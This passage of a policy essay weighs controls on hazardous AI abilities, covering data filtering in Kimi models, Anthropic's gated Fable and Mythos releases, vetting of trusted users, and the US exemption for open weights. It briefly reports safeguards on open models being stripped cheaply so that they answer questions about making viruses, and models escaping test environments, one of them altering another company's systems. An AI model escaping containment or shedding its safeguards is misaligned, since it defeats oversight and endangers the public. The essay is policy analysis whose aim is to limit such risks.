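Later tests strengthen the critic's case. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5 on three new cyber ranges (simulated networks for testing attacks), although neither model completed the hardest one. Five months after Anthropic restricted Mythos 5 to a few partners, anyone could download a model that had performed comparably on these ranges, even though its developer had tried to weaken it.

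Maier reports that Moonshot wanted to keep its open weights from pushing the limits of what AI can do in hacking, a more modest goal than preventing misuse. The company considers K3.1 Pro weaker than closed models the public has had for at least three months. It also argues that defenders can use an open model to check old code that rarely gets a security review. Removal may have met Moonshot's goal, but that goal allows more capability whenever a competitor releases a stronger closed model, much like the relative threshold in the White House framework. It sets no fixed limit on how dangerous an open model can be, as long as another company has already released one that is equally dangerous.

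Filtering reduced the small models in *Deep Ignorance* to guesswork but left K3.1 Pro solving four tasks in five. The two cases differ in several ways. Moonshot started from K3, which could already do a third of the tasks, and the tests measured different things. The most important difference may be that coding practice teaches much of what a hacker needs, whereas writing software doesn't teach a model virology. If so, filtering is more promising for biology than for computer security, but nobody has published a comparable test of biological knowledge, with and without filtering, in a model as large as K3.1 Pro. When O'Brien and colleagues wrote *Deep Ignorance* in 2025, several leading developers had mentioned filtering their data, but none had given precise details of what they removed or how well it worked.

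### How Anthropic gates Fable and Mythos

Anthropic leaves the ability in the model and controls who can use it. On 9 November it released Fable 5.2 to the public and Mythos 5.2 with restricted access. Both are versions of the same underlying model, the arrangement Anthropic also used in June. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, and organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2 through verification programmes.

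Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* explains that in most of the company's applications, cybersecurity questions flagged by Fable's safeguards go to an older model, Opus 4.8, and flagged biology questions go to Opus 5, instead of being refused outright. A student who asks how a vaccine works might therefore get a slightly weaker answer. A would-be attacker might get one too, so this rerouting protects the public only if the older model is much less dangerous or refuses the request.

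Gating has so far made Anthropic's best models more widely available. In April the company thought no existing safeguards were good enough for a public release of Mythos Preview. Less than three months later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). This is evidence against an openness advocate's expectation that every restriction will grow, because a gate on certain questions replaced a restriction on the whole model.

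Some honest users got worse answers because of the safeguards. Anthropic said in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests but triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Even a small percentage can affect many people. Suppose that 1,000 of a million sessions involve a malicious user and that the safeguards trigger in 4% of the million. If they catch all 1,000, they also flag 39,000 harmless sessions, so more than 97% of the flags are mistakes.

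Anthropic has reduced some of these errors. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85%, while continuing to bar dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) presented further changes as a response to customers' complaints about safeguards, price and data retention. By November, the safeguards seemed to have little effect on performance in general science. On one test of scientific research by AI agents, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% with its safeguards on, and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. That average does not show the effect on virologists, whose questions Fable is most likely to pass to a weaker model.

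Most users also give up some privacy, whatever they ask about, because Anthropic keeps Fable conversations for 30 days by default to monitor them for misuse. Eligible customers can still use Fable 5.2 without Anthropic retaining their data. The company is preparing automated monitoring for these customers that would run on records stored in their own systems.

Removal and gating can also work together. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could filter hazardous knowledge out of a closed model and connect the model to a separate database of that knowledge only for trusted users. Anyone who got past the model's safeguards would then find less of that knowledge to expose. The reported failure of Fable 5's safeguards in June might have caused less alarm if the underlying model had lacked the ability in question, although the Kimi results suggest that hacking ability would be hard to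 remove.

### Who counts as a trusted user

Gating shifts the difficult decision from what the model should do to which customers should have access. Carter and Butchello work through this decision in more detail than most in their framework for managed access to biological tools. The framework doesn't cover general-purpose models, but it addresses the same problem.

| Question | Anthropic's Fable and Mythos | Carter and Butchello's framework |
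|---|---|---|
| What gets a risk rating? | Each request | The whole tool |
| What can an unvetted user do? | Use Fable for everything, with weaker answers to flagged questions | Use tools at levels 1 and 2, but not at levels 3 and 4 |
| Can vetted users have the weights? | No | Yes, under conditions that depend on the level |
| Who checks the users? | Anthropic | The tool's developer or a shared platform |

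To rate a tool, a developer would first look up its type in a list of eight, such as protein engineering or the prediction of pathogens' properties, and consider the misuses described for that type. The rating can also rise if the tool was trained on new experimental data, can produce designs unlike anything in nature, or is useful across many kinds of organism. The last criterion would make the framework a poor fit for a chatbot, which is useful for nearly everything. Rating a chatbot as a single tool could restrict access to the whole model because of a few of its abilities. Anthropic avoids this by judging each request separately.

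The user checks are modelled on those used by companies that sell synthetic DNA, which already vet customers who order sequences resembling those of dangerous pathogens. At level 3, the provider might hold a video call or look at a government identity document, then check that the applicant has published papers or works for an organisation with a relevant mission. These checks take time, and some experts Carter and Butchello interviewed also mentioned hosting bills and legal fees. University laboratories with high staff turnover might struggle to maintain any system. A large AI company can run such checks much more easily. If managed access became compulsory, small developers might have to use somebody else's platform or stop offering their riskier tools.

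Some scientists could also have good reason not to identify themselves. One interviewee thought researchers might fear funding cuts or intimidation if others learned what they were studying. Foreign scientists might not trust a platform run by the US government, although national laboratories are among the institutions best equipped to build one.

A retired programmer might maintain a small free software project that thousands of companies use. This person has an excellent reason to look for flaws in it, but no employer, publications or grant. A strict check would turn the programmer away, while a lenient one might admit a criminal with a convincing website. Carter and Butchello allow for a "reasonable explanation" when the usual evidence is missing, and one of their interviewees wanted a person, not an automated system, to make such decisions. Human review would be fairer to unusual applicants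 but would make the outcome harder to predict.

Because the company decides who gets access, a security firm that competes with one of Anthropic's partners, or a journalist investigating Anthropic, might want an independent body to hear an appeal. Openness advocates have a broader worry, which follows from the earlier point about shared costs. Once a company has filters that sort questions by subject and staff who vet customers, it can restrict another subject at little extra cost. Anthropic already names chemistry, alongside cybersecurity and biology, as a field in which people could misuse Fable 5.2.

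### How removal and gating do on the four tests

Gating does well at restricting only the requests that give a reason for control. The danger of explaining how to make a virus spread more easily is no reason to restrict the translation of a recipe, and Fable can treat the two requests differently. The line is harder to draw within a field, since the same answer about a software flaw can help someone repair it or exploit it. Removal can't distinguish between users, so it withholds the ability from defenders as well as attackers. In biology, removal can at least leave most other subjects intact, but in computer security, Moonshot would probably have had to damage the model's ordinary coding to remove much more of its hacking ability.

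Whether these controls cover enough of the threat depends on the ability and on who adopts them. Both apply to general-purpose models, which addresses the main nonproliferation complaint about narrow controls. But Anthropic and Moonshot acted voluntarily, and a gate on one company's model does little if a comparable model is available without one. Someone whom Anthropic denies access to Mythos 5.2 can download K3.1 Pro and get roughly what Mythos 5 offered in June. For hacking, Anthropic's gate therefore mainly protects its newest models' advantage over the best open ones.

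Openness advocates can accept removal more easily than gating because the developer can still publish the weights, but judging by the evidence from Kimi, removal leaves most of the hacking ability in place. Gating can withhold much more, but only while the weights stay private, so it offers little to people who want to run and study models themselves. Filtering out biological knowledge comes closest to satisfying both camps, if the results from small models hold for large ones.

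Whether developers could tell beforehand what is allowed would depend on how lawmakers wrote the rule. Developers could comply with a requirement to filter out certain kinds of data before training began, but if the rule set a maximum score on a hacking test, they would find out only after training whether their model met it. Moonshot would probably have satisfied a filtering requirement, but its model's score of 81% would exceed any strict limit. With gating, a company can easily tell whether it has a filter and a vetting process, but not whether the next person who tries to get around the filter will succeed.

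Removal looks like a weak long-term control on hacking. K3.1 Pro solved more than twice as many tasks as K3 even though Moonshot had taken out the security material, and better general coding will probably raise the scores of later models in the same way. A gate lasts longer because developers can extend it to other models that have the ability. Anthropic's security customers already have to apply for advanced cyber capabilities in the cheaper Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 as well as in Mythos. As openness advocates predict, the control covers more models as they improve, but ordinary users lose access only to the hazardous part of each one.

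The help available without vetting can also increase. In June, flagged questions to Fable 5 went to Opus 4.8. By November, Anthropic was still sending flagged cybersecurity questions to Opus 4.8, but biology questions went to the newer Opus 5. If a company replaces the fallback model every time it releases a better one, the public will gradually get more capable answers to flagged questions. As with a relative threshold, this is easier to justify for hacking than for biology, where the company would need evidence that the newer fallback model is safe, not just weaker than its best model.

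## Boundaries set by whether weights are released

A developer that publishes a model's weights can filter the training data first, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro, but it can't restrict who uses the abilities that remain. If a hazardous ability remains after filtering, a government that wants to keep it scarce has to block the release of the whole model.

For this reason, openness advocates think scope creep would do the most harm here. Fable 5's users got their model back after 18 days, but when a government blocks the release of weights, people also lose every version that others would have built from them. The blogger Scott Alexander, who calls himself neutral on the question, argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that only open weights let an AI truly belong to its user. Users of a closed model depend on a company that can change its rules.

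Advocates of nonproliferation see open weights as the largest gap because nobody can recall them or monitor their use. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, describes a demonstration by Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI. Yoon asked a Chinese open-weight model, with its guardrails removed, how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and the model answered. The laboratory trials with novices showed that getting an answer is a long way from making a working virus, but no company could have noticed Yoon's request.

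### Kimi K3 and the letter of July 2026

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. It approached the performance of the best American models at a fraction of the cost. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) cites a report of 20 July that US officials were considering procurement limits, regulatory pressure and security warnings in response, to discourage American companies from using Chinese models. A year earlier, the Commerce Department had considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List of foreign organisations that American firms need a licence to deal with.

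On 24 July, technology companies replied with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). More than 200 companies and other organisations signed it, including Nvidia, Meta, Amazon and Hugging Face, but Anthropic did not. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, Google and OpenAI did not sign at first but did so over the following weekend.

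The letter argues that open weights let universities and small firms build on advanced models without training their own, keep prices down through competition, and free customers from dependence on one supplier. It acknowledges that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" because developers lose control of the weights and modified versions are hard to trace. But it argues that defenders need models as capable as attackers' models, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

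Many signatories had a commercial interest in the outcome. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out the servers. DoorDash, the food delivery company, was using Chinese models itself. OpenAI and Google sell access to closed models, so their support is harder to explain by self-interest, although signing had little downside for them.

Anthropic's absence led critics, including David Sacks, to accuse it of using safety to protect its business. Amodei replied on 27 July, in a post published by Anthropic, that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He wrote that stopping American businesses from using them would not stop criminals, who probably operate outside legitimate American businesses. His main worry was that an authoritarian government might build the most powerful AI, and he noted that it could keep that model secret.

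Amodei instead asked for tighter controls on chips, a crackdown on large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He agreed with the letter about competition and customer control, but disagreed that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He feared that a capable model might quickly help someone make a pandemic virus, while building defences would take years.

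### Models "that don't have dangerous capabilities"

Amodei called open-weight models a public good if they "don't have dangerous capabilities". How much this condition permits depends on what "dangerous" means.

Suppose it means a fixed level of ability. In the earlier example, the best closed model scored 100 on a hacking scale in June 2026, and scores doubled every four months. Suppose also that danger begins at 100 and that open models trail closed ones by four months. In June 2026 the best open model scores 50, and its developer may publish it. By June 2027 the best closed model scores 800 and the best open one could score 400, but developers may publish only models that score below 100. The limit is the same and developers may still publish everything they could before, but the best permitted open model has gone from half the best closed model's score to less than an eighth of it.

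A test that applied equally to open and closed models could still have this unequal effect. A closed model that scores 800 might pass because its safeguards keep the public from using its dangerous capabilities. An open model can't pass that way if its users can easily remove the safeguards. Amodei wanted testing to settle whether developers can reduce the risk of open models, and mentioned research on modular training that might help. If that research fails, a test that took safeguards into account would favour companies like his.

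"Dangerous" could instead refer to uplift. An open model would then be acceptable if attackers could already get equally good help elsewhere, much as Moonshot argued when it released K3.1 Pro. This limit would rise as other models improve, so it would delay open releases but not permanently prevent them. Amodei did not choose between the two readings, though his fears about biology fit a fixed limit better.

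He also did not say in the post what should happen to an open model that fails. Under his June proposal, the government could block its release, which amounts to a ban for an open-weight model. Anthropic can therefore oppose a ban on the whole category and still support rules that would one day exclude every leading open model. Alexander found the statement ambiguous for a similar reason, since the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year.

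The industry letter is no clearer about its limits. It warns against "premature restrictions" without explaining when a restriction would stop being premature. It also calls for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", which suggests that the signatories might accept restrictions after an attack, though for biology that could be too late.

### The August exemption

Eight days after Amodei's post, the White House briefed companies on its voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models, which excludes open models. Axios reported that the text explicitly rules out reading it as a restriction on open models that are already public. Because the clause applies only after release, it would not prevent officials from asking to see a model beforehand. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes the exemption as covering models made by American companies.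 Chinese developers were unlikely to submit their models anyway.

The exemption looked temporary from the start. At the same briefing, officials told companies that they might add open models later, according to the Daily Signal. A White House official then told *WIRED* that this would probably happen within months, once open models were as capable as Mythos or GPT-5.6. 凤凰网's *消息称白宫态度转变拟扩大AI监管，开放模型也将被纳入* (2026), a Chinese summary of the *WIRED* story, adds that officials shared smaller developers' fear that businesses would prefer officially approved closed models. But a review of up to 30 days could also slow open developers. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed the framework's coverage as unknown to outsiders.

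The government reviewed the models that companies could already monitor and left out open-weight models, which nobody can monitor. This boundary does not follow from either camp's argument. Narayanan and Kapoor expected that a government trying to keep a capability scarce would end up restricting open weights, and nonproliferation advocates would put the control where monitoring is hardest.

MacCarthy considers it indefensible to exempt a model from testing just because its developer intends to release the weights, and uses two Meta models to show why. During a security test, Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model, reached the internet because of a testing company's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2, which would exempt that model from testing. Kimi K3 also escaped its test environment, but did not break into anyone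 else's systems.

People often object that testing an open model is pointless because attackers can simply remove its safeguards. MacCarthy replies that people can also get around a closed model's safeguards by distilling or retraining the model, although its developer may notice and cut them off. The objection does not apply to accidents like Meta's, where nobody had removed the safeguards and better testing might have helped.

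A review also needs consequences for models that fail. MacCarthy would have the government ban dangerous open models and enforce the ban through cloud companies and download sites such as Hugging Face. This could work better than expected for the largest open models, because most people would have to rent the computers to run them. K3.1 Pro, for example, has nearly three trillion parameters, takes up well over a terabyte and needs expensive hardware. Smaller models would be much harder to stop. MacCarthy concedes that offshore servers are beyond the reach of American law and wants China's cooperation. Cloud companies would also have to find out which models their customers run, and openness advocates could reasonably regard that as the licensing regime they feared.

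### Why officials spared open models

One simple explanation is the difficulty of enforcement. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quoted Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy as saying that a voluntary review "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models. Difficulty of enforcement explains the treatment of Moonshot but not of Meta, Nvidia or Amazon, because officials could have asked those companies to submit a model before publishing it.

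Industry support helps explain the rest. MacCarthy partly credits a campaign led by Nvidia and the newly formed Little Tech Association. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump and two cabinet secretaries in the week before the briefing. In June, by contrast, Anthropic had faced the Commerce Department largely alone. The pattern resembles the fight over encryption, in which large companies helped narrow a control that was costing them money.

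Competition with China is another argument for exempting open models. If Washington slowed American open models, businesses that wanted cheap AI could turn to Chinese ones. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seemed to fear a closed AI oligopoly more than Chinese competition. But Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House, thought the exemption could help Chinese open-source companies.

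Officials also gave up little by exempting open models in August. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) noted in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that open models did not yet match the best American closed ones. A framework limited to state-of-the-art models might have left them out anyway. If this was the main reason for the exemption, it should become harder to defend as open models improve, though industry support and competition with China could preserve it for longer.

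### How far open models trail

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open and closed models in days. For each open model, it counts from the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high on an index of general ability to the day the open model's weights became public.

| Open-weight model | Developer | Days behind when the weights came out |
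|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon | 175 |

The average gap for these five is 107 days, about three and a half months. The gap also grows between releases. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November but 93 days behind on 3 December, because no better open model had come out.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models are a little over four months behind closed ones, measured by the length of task they can complete. Mozilla signed the July letter and favours open models. The report also estimates that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. They seem unlikely to catch up so neatly, because some open developers distil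 closed models and would run out of better models to copy.

These measures cover general ability and leave out models that companies keep private. On hacking specifically, the House Homeland Security Committee reports that in September an American AI developer found that a new open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu was comparable to Mythos Preview at building complete attacks. Mythos Preview was only five months old at the time. Zhipu was already on the Entity List, but anyone could download its model.

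A gap of a few months gives society an adaptation buffer, which is time to build defences after a dangerous capability first appears and before it is widely available. The gap also shows how far a review would set open developers back. If a 30-day review had delayed Amazon's Ergo by its full length, the model would have come out 205 days behind instead of 175, while Chinese developers published without waiting. Amazon could have avoided some of that delay by starting the review before the model was ready for release.

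### Pressure to end the exemption

In the autumn, Congress paid more attention to where models came from than to whether their weights were open. A bill that advanced in September would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). On 20 November, the Republican chairmen of two House committees released a report on American companies' use of Chinese models, which the Select Committee on the CCP announced in *Joint Investigation Report* (2026). The chairmen compared these models to the cheap Huawei and ZTE telecoms equipment that Congress later spent $5 billion to remove.

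The chairmen's 12 recommendations include an American open-weight initiative, a standard for recording where models come from, and systematic tests of Chinese models. They would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). The chairmen want open-weight developers in the United States to have access to federal computing resources, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. So two leading advocates of tougher rules on Chinese models also want more American open-weight models.

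The chairmen gave two reasons for concern, and each supports a different boundary. The first was that businesses might come to depend on Chinese developers, whose models could also behave in hidden ways. This applies only to Chinese models. The second was that anyone could use the models to hack, which would also be true of an equally capable American model. Barring Chinese models from government contracts would do little about hacking, for the reason Amodei gave in July. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) cites the report's estimate that $4,400 was enough to cut the share of requests Zhipu's model refused from about 95% to between 3% and 6%. Safeguards on an American open model might be no harder to remove.

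Administration officials had discussed a milder measure that would make companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). They hoped to discourage such use without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. The administration had so far taken no punitive action against Chinese AI companies. A disclosure rule wouldn't stop companies from using Chinese models, but it would show officials which companies to approach if they wanted a ban later, much as gun registration does in Volokh's example.

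A serious attack could change these calculations. Alexander predicts that criminals will use open models to do billions of dollars of damage, after which "everyone will panic and ban open-weights AI". He expects much the same in biology, because he thinks AI will make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, and even an anthrax mailing that killed two people would bring a ban. He therefore advises people who worry about AI to save their political capital for dangers that come without warning. He admits that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that the first attack may be a large one.

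In late September and early October, an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions, reportedly using an open-source Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The House chairmen cited the case as an early warning, yet by early December the United States had not banned open weights. This suggests that a damaging attack is not enough by itself to bring a ban. It does not refute Alexander's prediction, since the attack happened abroad and may not count as the disaster he had in mind.

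A ban would also come too late to remove models that people had already downloaded. As with a relative threshold, this is easier to tolerate for hacking than for biology, so Alexander's advice to wait for a first disaster is much safer for hacking.

An ordinary product release might end the exemption sooner. Officials reportedly planned to include open models once they matched Mythos or GPT-5.6. Ergo, an American open model that Amazon released on 1 December, scored about the same on Raschka's index as Fable 5, which uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5. This general score does not show that Ergo is as good at hacking, but it is close enough that officials now have to decide whether to include it.

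### How the release of weights does on the four tests

The reasons for controlling a model can apply whether or not its weights are released. If hacking ability justifies a review of a closed model, it justifies at least as much scrutiny of an equally capable open one, whose release is permanent. Openness alone does not justify control, since a weak open model can do little harm. But publishing the weights makes a dangerous ability harder to contain, which is a good reason to test a capable model more carefully.

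The exemption also leaves out a growing part of the threat, since attackers can switch to open models as these improve. Reviewing American open models would address only part of this problem, because the most capable open models are Chinese.

This boundary is more predictable than almost any other. A developer knows before training whether it intends to publish the weights, so it doesn't need a classified benchmark to tell which side of the boundary its model falls on. The boundary is harder to apply when a company changes its mind or releases a model in stages. K3.1 Pro, for example, was available for 12 days before Moonshot published the weights. If an American company did the same, officials would have to decide whether the model was closed on the day it launched. A company might even avoid a review by promising to publish its weights and then delaying.

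Weights will be either public or private however capable models become, so the distinction will not go out of date. It is the kind of visible line that Schelling thought people could hold even when the reasons for it were weak. But the line he described against using nuclear weapons grew stronger with each year of restraint, while officials were discussing how to end this one on the day they presented it. They also tied its end to the abilities of open models, which improve every few months.

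## Rules that could keep a boundary in place

The exemption for open weights is easy to understand, but officials were already planning to end it when they presented it. A clear line lasts only if people share a reason to keep it or rules make it hard to move.

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the philosopher John Rawls distinguished two ways people with conflicting beliefs can keep an agreement. In a modus vivendi, each side keeps the terms because breaking them would harm its own interests, as two hostile states might observe a treaty. If one side becomes much stronger, it has little reason to keep them. In an overlapping consensus, each side supports the terms because of its own principles, and would keep them even if it could impose its own terms. Rawls's example was religious toleration. In the sixteenth century, Catholics and Protestants both thought a ruler should uphold the true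 faith, so toleration lasted only while neither side could dominate, but later generations came to support it on principle.

Rawls was writing about the basic principles of a society, but his distinction suggests testing any line between the two AI camps by asking whether each camp would keep it if it had the votes to move it.

The open-weight exemption fails that test because it depends on industry's influence and on how far open models trail closed ones, both of which can change within months. An agreement on hacking might do better. Narayanan and Kapoor support giving defenders time to prepare, and Anthropic wants investment in defences, so each camp could support a short delay for its own reasons. The camps are further apart on models that could help someone make a pandemic virus, because the danger, and therefore the restriction, might last for years. An agreement there would probably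 be a modus vivendi. Rawls thought such arrangements could grow into real agreement as people learned to trust each other, and rules that make the boundary slow or difficult to change would give the camps time to do so.

### Who may move the line

One way to slow a control's expansion is to let only the legislature widen it. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026, does this in part. It covers developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. Section 3(f) lets officials raise that threshold but not lower it. They must review it at least every two years and publish their reasons.

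This would block the small technical extensions that Volokh expected voters to overlook. It also partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor's demand that people who propose restrictions say where they would stop. But if developers learn to build dangerous models with fewer calculations, officials will have to wait for Congress to act. Even if officials do nothing, the rule can cover more developers, because more of them will cross the threshold as computing gets cheaper. The bill also limits whom officials can regulate more tightly than what they can demand, since they would set minimum requirements for companies' safety plans and review them every year.

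*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes a ratchet in the opposite direction, under which safety standards would "never fall below a level already set". Congress could adopt both ideas and apply increasingly strict rules to a small group of developers. Openness advocates would still want to know how anyone could relax a standard if a danger turned out to be minor.

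A public threshold guards against officials secretly widening a rule, as they could with the unpublished federal framework. De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that export rules on encryption specified key lengths while the government kept its assessment methods secret. For AI, she similarly suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing a screen that lets developers predict before training ends whether officials will review a model. Because developers could aim just below the screen, as Nvidia did with its chips, De Mooy wants officials to be able to update the criteria. Section 3(f) partly removes that flexibility.

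### Expiry dates and deadlines

An expiry date requires supporters of a control to win approval for it again. In the earlier voting example, swing voters backed general control because the evaluation office already existed. Suppose the office must close unless voters renew it, and most of its cost is ongoing salaries. At renewal, the swing voters would again compare a value of 7 with the full cost of 10, and general control would fail. The expiry date protects openness advocates only if the renewal vote comes before any vote to widen the control.

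However, renewal can become routine. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 set expiry dates for 16 surveillance powers, and in 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent. Nonproliferation advocates worry instead that a deadlocked Congress will let a control lapse while the danger remains.

The bills of 2026 contain few expiry dates. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes an earlier draft by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan that would override state AI laws for three years. The time limit applies to that override, not to a control on AI. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists no expiry date for the FRONTIER Act as a whole.

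The Act does limit how long emergency orders can last. These orders would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final order 90 days. To keep a model off the market for a year, the secretary would need a provisional order, a final order and three renewals, each with a new finding based on current facts. But the same official makes every finding, so a renewal is a weaker check than a fresh vote.

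Reviews can also have deadlines. De Mooy would let the developer go ahead if time runs out, unless officials invoke a specific legal power and explain why. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) identified the weakness of such deadlines in a proposal for compulsory tests by CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. If the testers can't finish in time, developers can release their models anyway. If five companies each released six models a year and the centre could test only 12, the other 18 would reach the public without a completed test.

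### Proof of uplift

A legislature could also require officials to show uplift before they restrict a model. The FRONTIER Act comes close to this for weapons. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. An AI model's help with a weapon counts only if it "is not publicly available". The definition also excludes information that people can find in much the same form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model.

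So the exclusion covers a chatbot that repeats a textbook, but not one that repeats what a rival's chatbot tells everyone. Anthropic defended Fable 5 by arguing that weaker public models could reproduce the reported exploit. That defence would not fit the exclusion, though the company could still argue that the help was publicly available. Leaving other AI models out of the comparison stops the limit from rising whenever a competitor releases something dangerous, but it could also let officials hold back a model that gives attackers nothing new.

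An uplift requirement protects openness advocates from restrictions based on speculation, but how well it does so depends on who bears the burden of proof. The laboratory trial with novices, for example, left open whether AI had helped them at all. A model with that result could be released openly if officials had to prove uplift, but not if the developer had to prove safety. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) favours the second approach for advanced open-weight models, arguing that developers should publish them only with credible evidence that they can effectively reduce the risks.

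### Disclosure and review

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress wants every government restriction on a model, whatever its legal basis, to come with public disclosure and access to the courts. He would include restrictions on open-weight models, and suggests that Congress might also be given the power to override restrictions. These measures would make it easier to notice and challenge the widening of a control, though they would not prevent it.

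The override would probably be the weakest of these rules. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 1983, Congress has been able to cancel an executive decision only by passing a law, which the president can veto. Overturning a restriction that the president supported would therefore usually take two-thirds of both houses. A rule that ended each restriction unless Congress approved it would be much stronger, but deadlock could then end a justified restriction.

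The FRONTIER Act includes disclosure and judicial review, and the withdrawal of Fable 5 shows how they might work:

1. The commerce secretary issues a provisional order after a preliminary judgement that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Unless the danger is too urgent, Anthropic first gets a chance to respond and fix the problem.
2. The order explains its basis, what would end it and any repair that would help. Congress receives a copy within three days.
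3. Anthropic has 10 days to ask for a hearing, at which the secretary has to justify the order. The secretary has 30 days from the request to decide.
4. If the secretary then issues a final order, the government publishes it, with redactions if necessary, and Anthropic can challenge it in a federal court in Washington.

Under the Act, Anthropic would have learned more than it says it learned from the June letter. But while a provisional order is in force, the government doesn't have to publish it, and courts can hear only claims that the Act itself is unconstitutional. Fable 5 was back in less than three weeks, so the episode could have ended before a judge considered whether the evidence was good enough.

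The Act's stronger protection is a clause that makes these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. An export-control letter issued on that ground would be unenforceable. Officials could try to avoid the clause by giving another reason, such as preventing foreign companies from copying the model.

### Agreeing in advance when to widen

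In a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Holden Karnofsky proposed "if-then commitments". If a model has a certain capability, the developer must delay the model until certain protections are in place. In his main example, the capability is guiding a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. The developer would then have to ensure that determined users could not get this help from the model and that terrorists were very unlikely to obtain its weights.

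Unlike scope creep, this kind of widening is planned, because people decide beforehand what evidence would justify stricter rules. Karnofsky thinks this could appeal both to people who expect the capability soon and to those who doubt it will ever arrive, because the doubters expect the rules to require little more than testing. The agreement then rests more on differing predictions than on a shared principle, and whichever side turns out to be wrong may want to renegotiate.

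Openness advocates may see such a commitment as a way to expand controls by arranging them in advance. Legislators would vote once, when the rule restricted almost nothing, and the restriction would take effect years later without another vote. It might also take effect before a model has the capability in question, because, as Karnofsky notes, the tests are usually easier than the real task and a commitment can include a margin by applying when the capability merely seems close. Once the restriction took effect, the requirement to protect the weights would rule out an open release. A more balanced commitment would also specify what evidence would loosen the rule, such as new trials that found no uplift.

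### Restrictions that end when defences are ready

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner accepts that AI could soon help attackers do enormous harm, but thinks indefinite restrictions would fail because the cost of reaching a given capability falls quickly once a developer has reached it. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster may run on a gaming chip a couple of years later. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium each year. Eventually inspectors would have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

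Toner would instead use the adaptation buffer, the time before a new capability becomes widely available, to build defences. Governments and companies can lengthen this buffer by delaying wide release or forecasting the capability sooner. The restriction is designed as a way station to resilience rather than to wider control.

Whether the buffer is long enough depends on the defence. The figures below are illustrative, except the four-month figure, which is roughly how far open models trail closed ones.

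| | Repairing software | Preparing for an engineered virus |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed to build defences | 6 months | 60 months |
| Warning before the capability appears | 2 months | 12 months |
| Time before open models catch up | 4 months | 4 months |
| Extra delay needed | None | 44 months |

The software case needs no new restriction, but in the virus case a government would have to keep the capability scarce for almost four more years while it became steadily cheaper to reproduce. That is close to the policy Toner rejects. An extra month of warning would help as much as an extra month of restriction, without taking a model away from anyone. Toner thought company tests had already given enough warning about models that could help novices make known pathogens, so work on defences should start.

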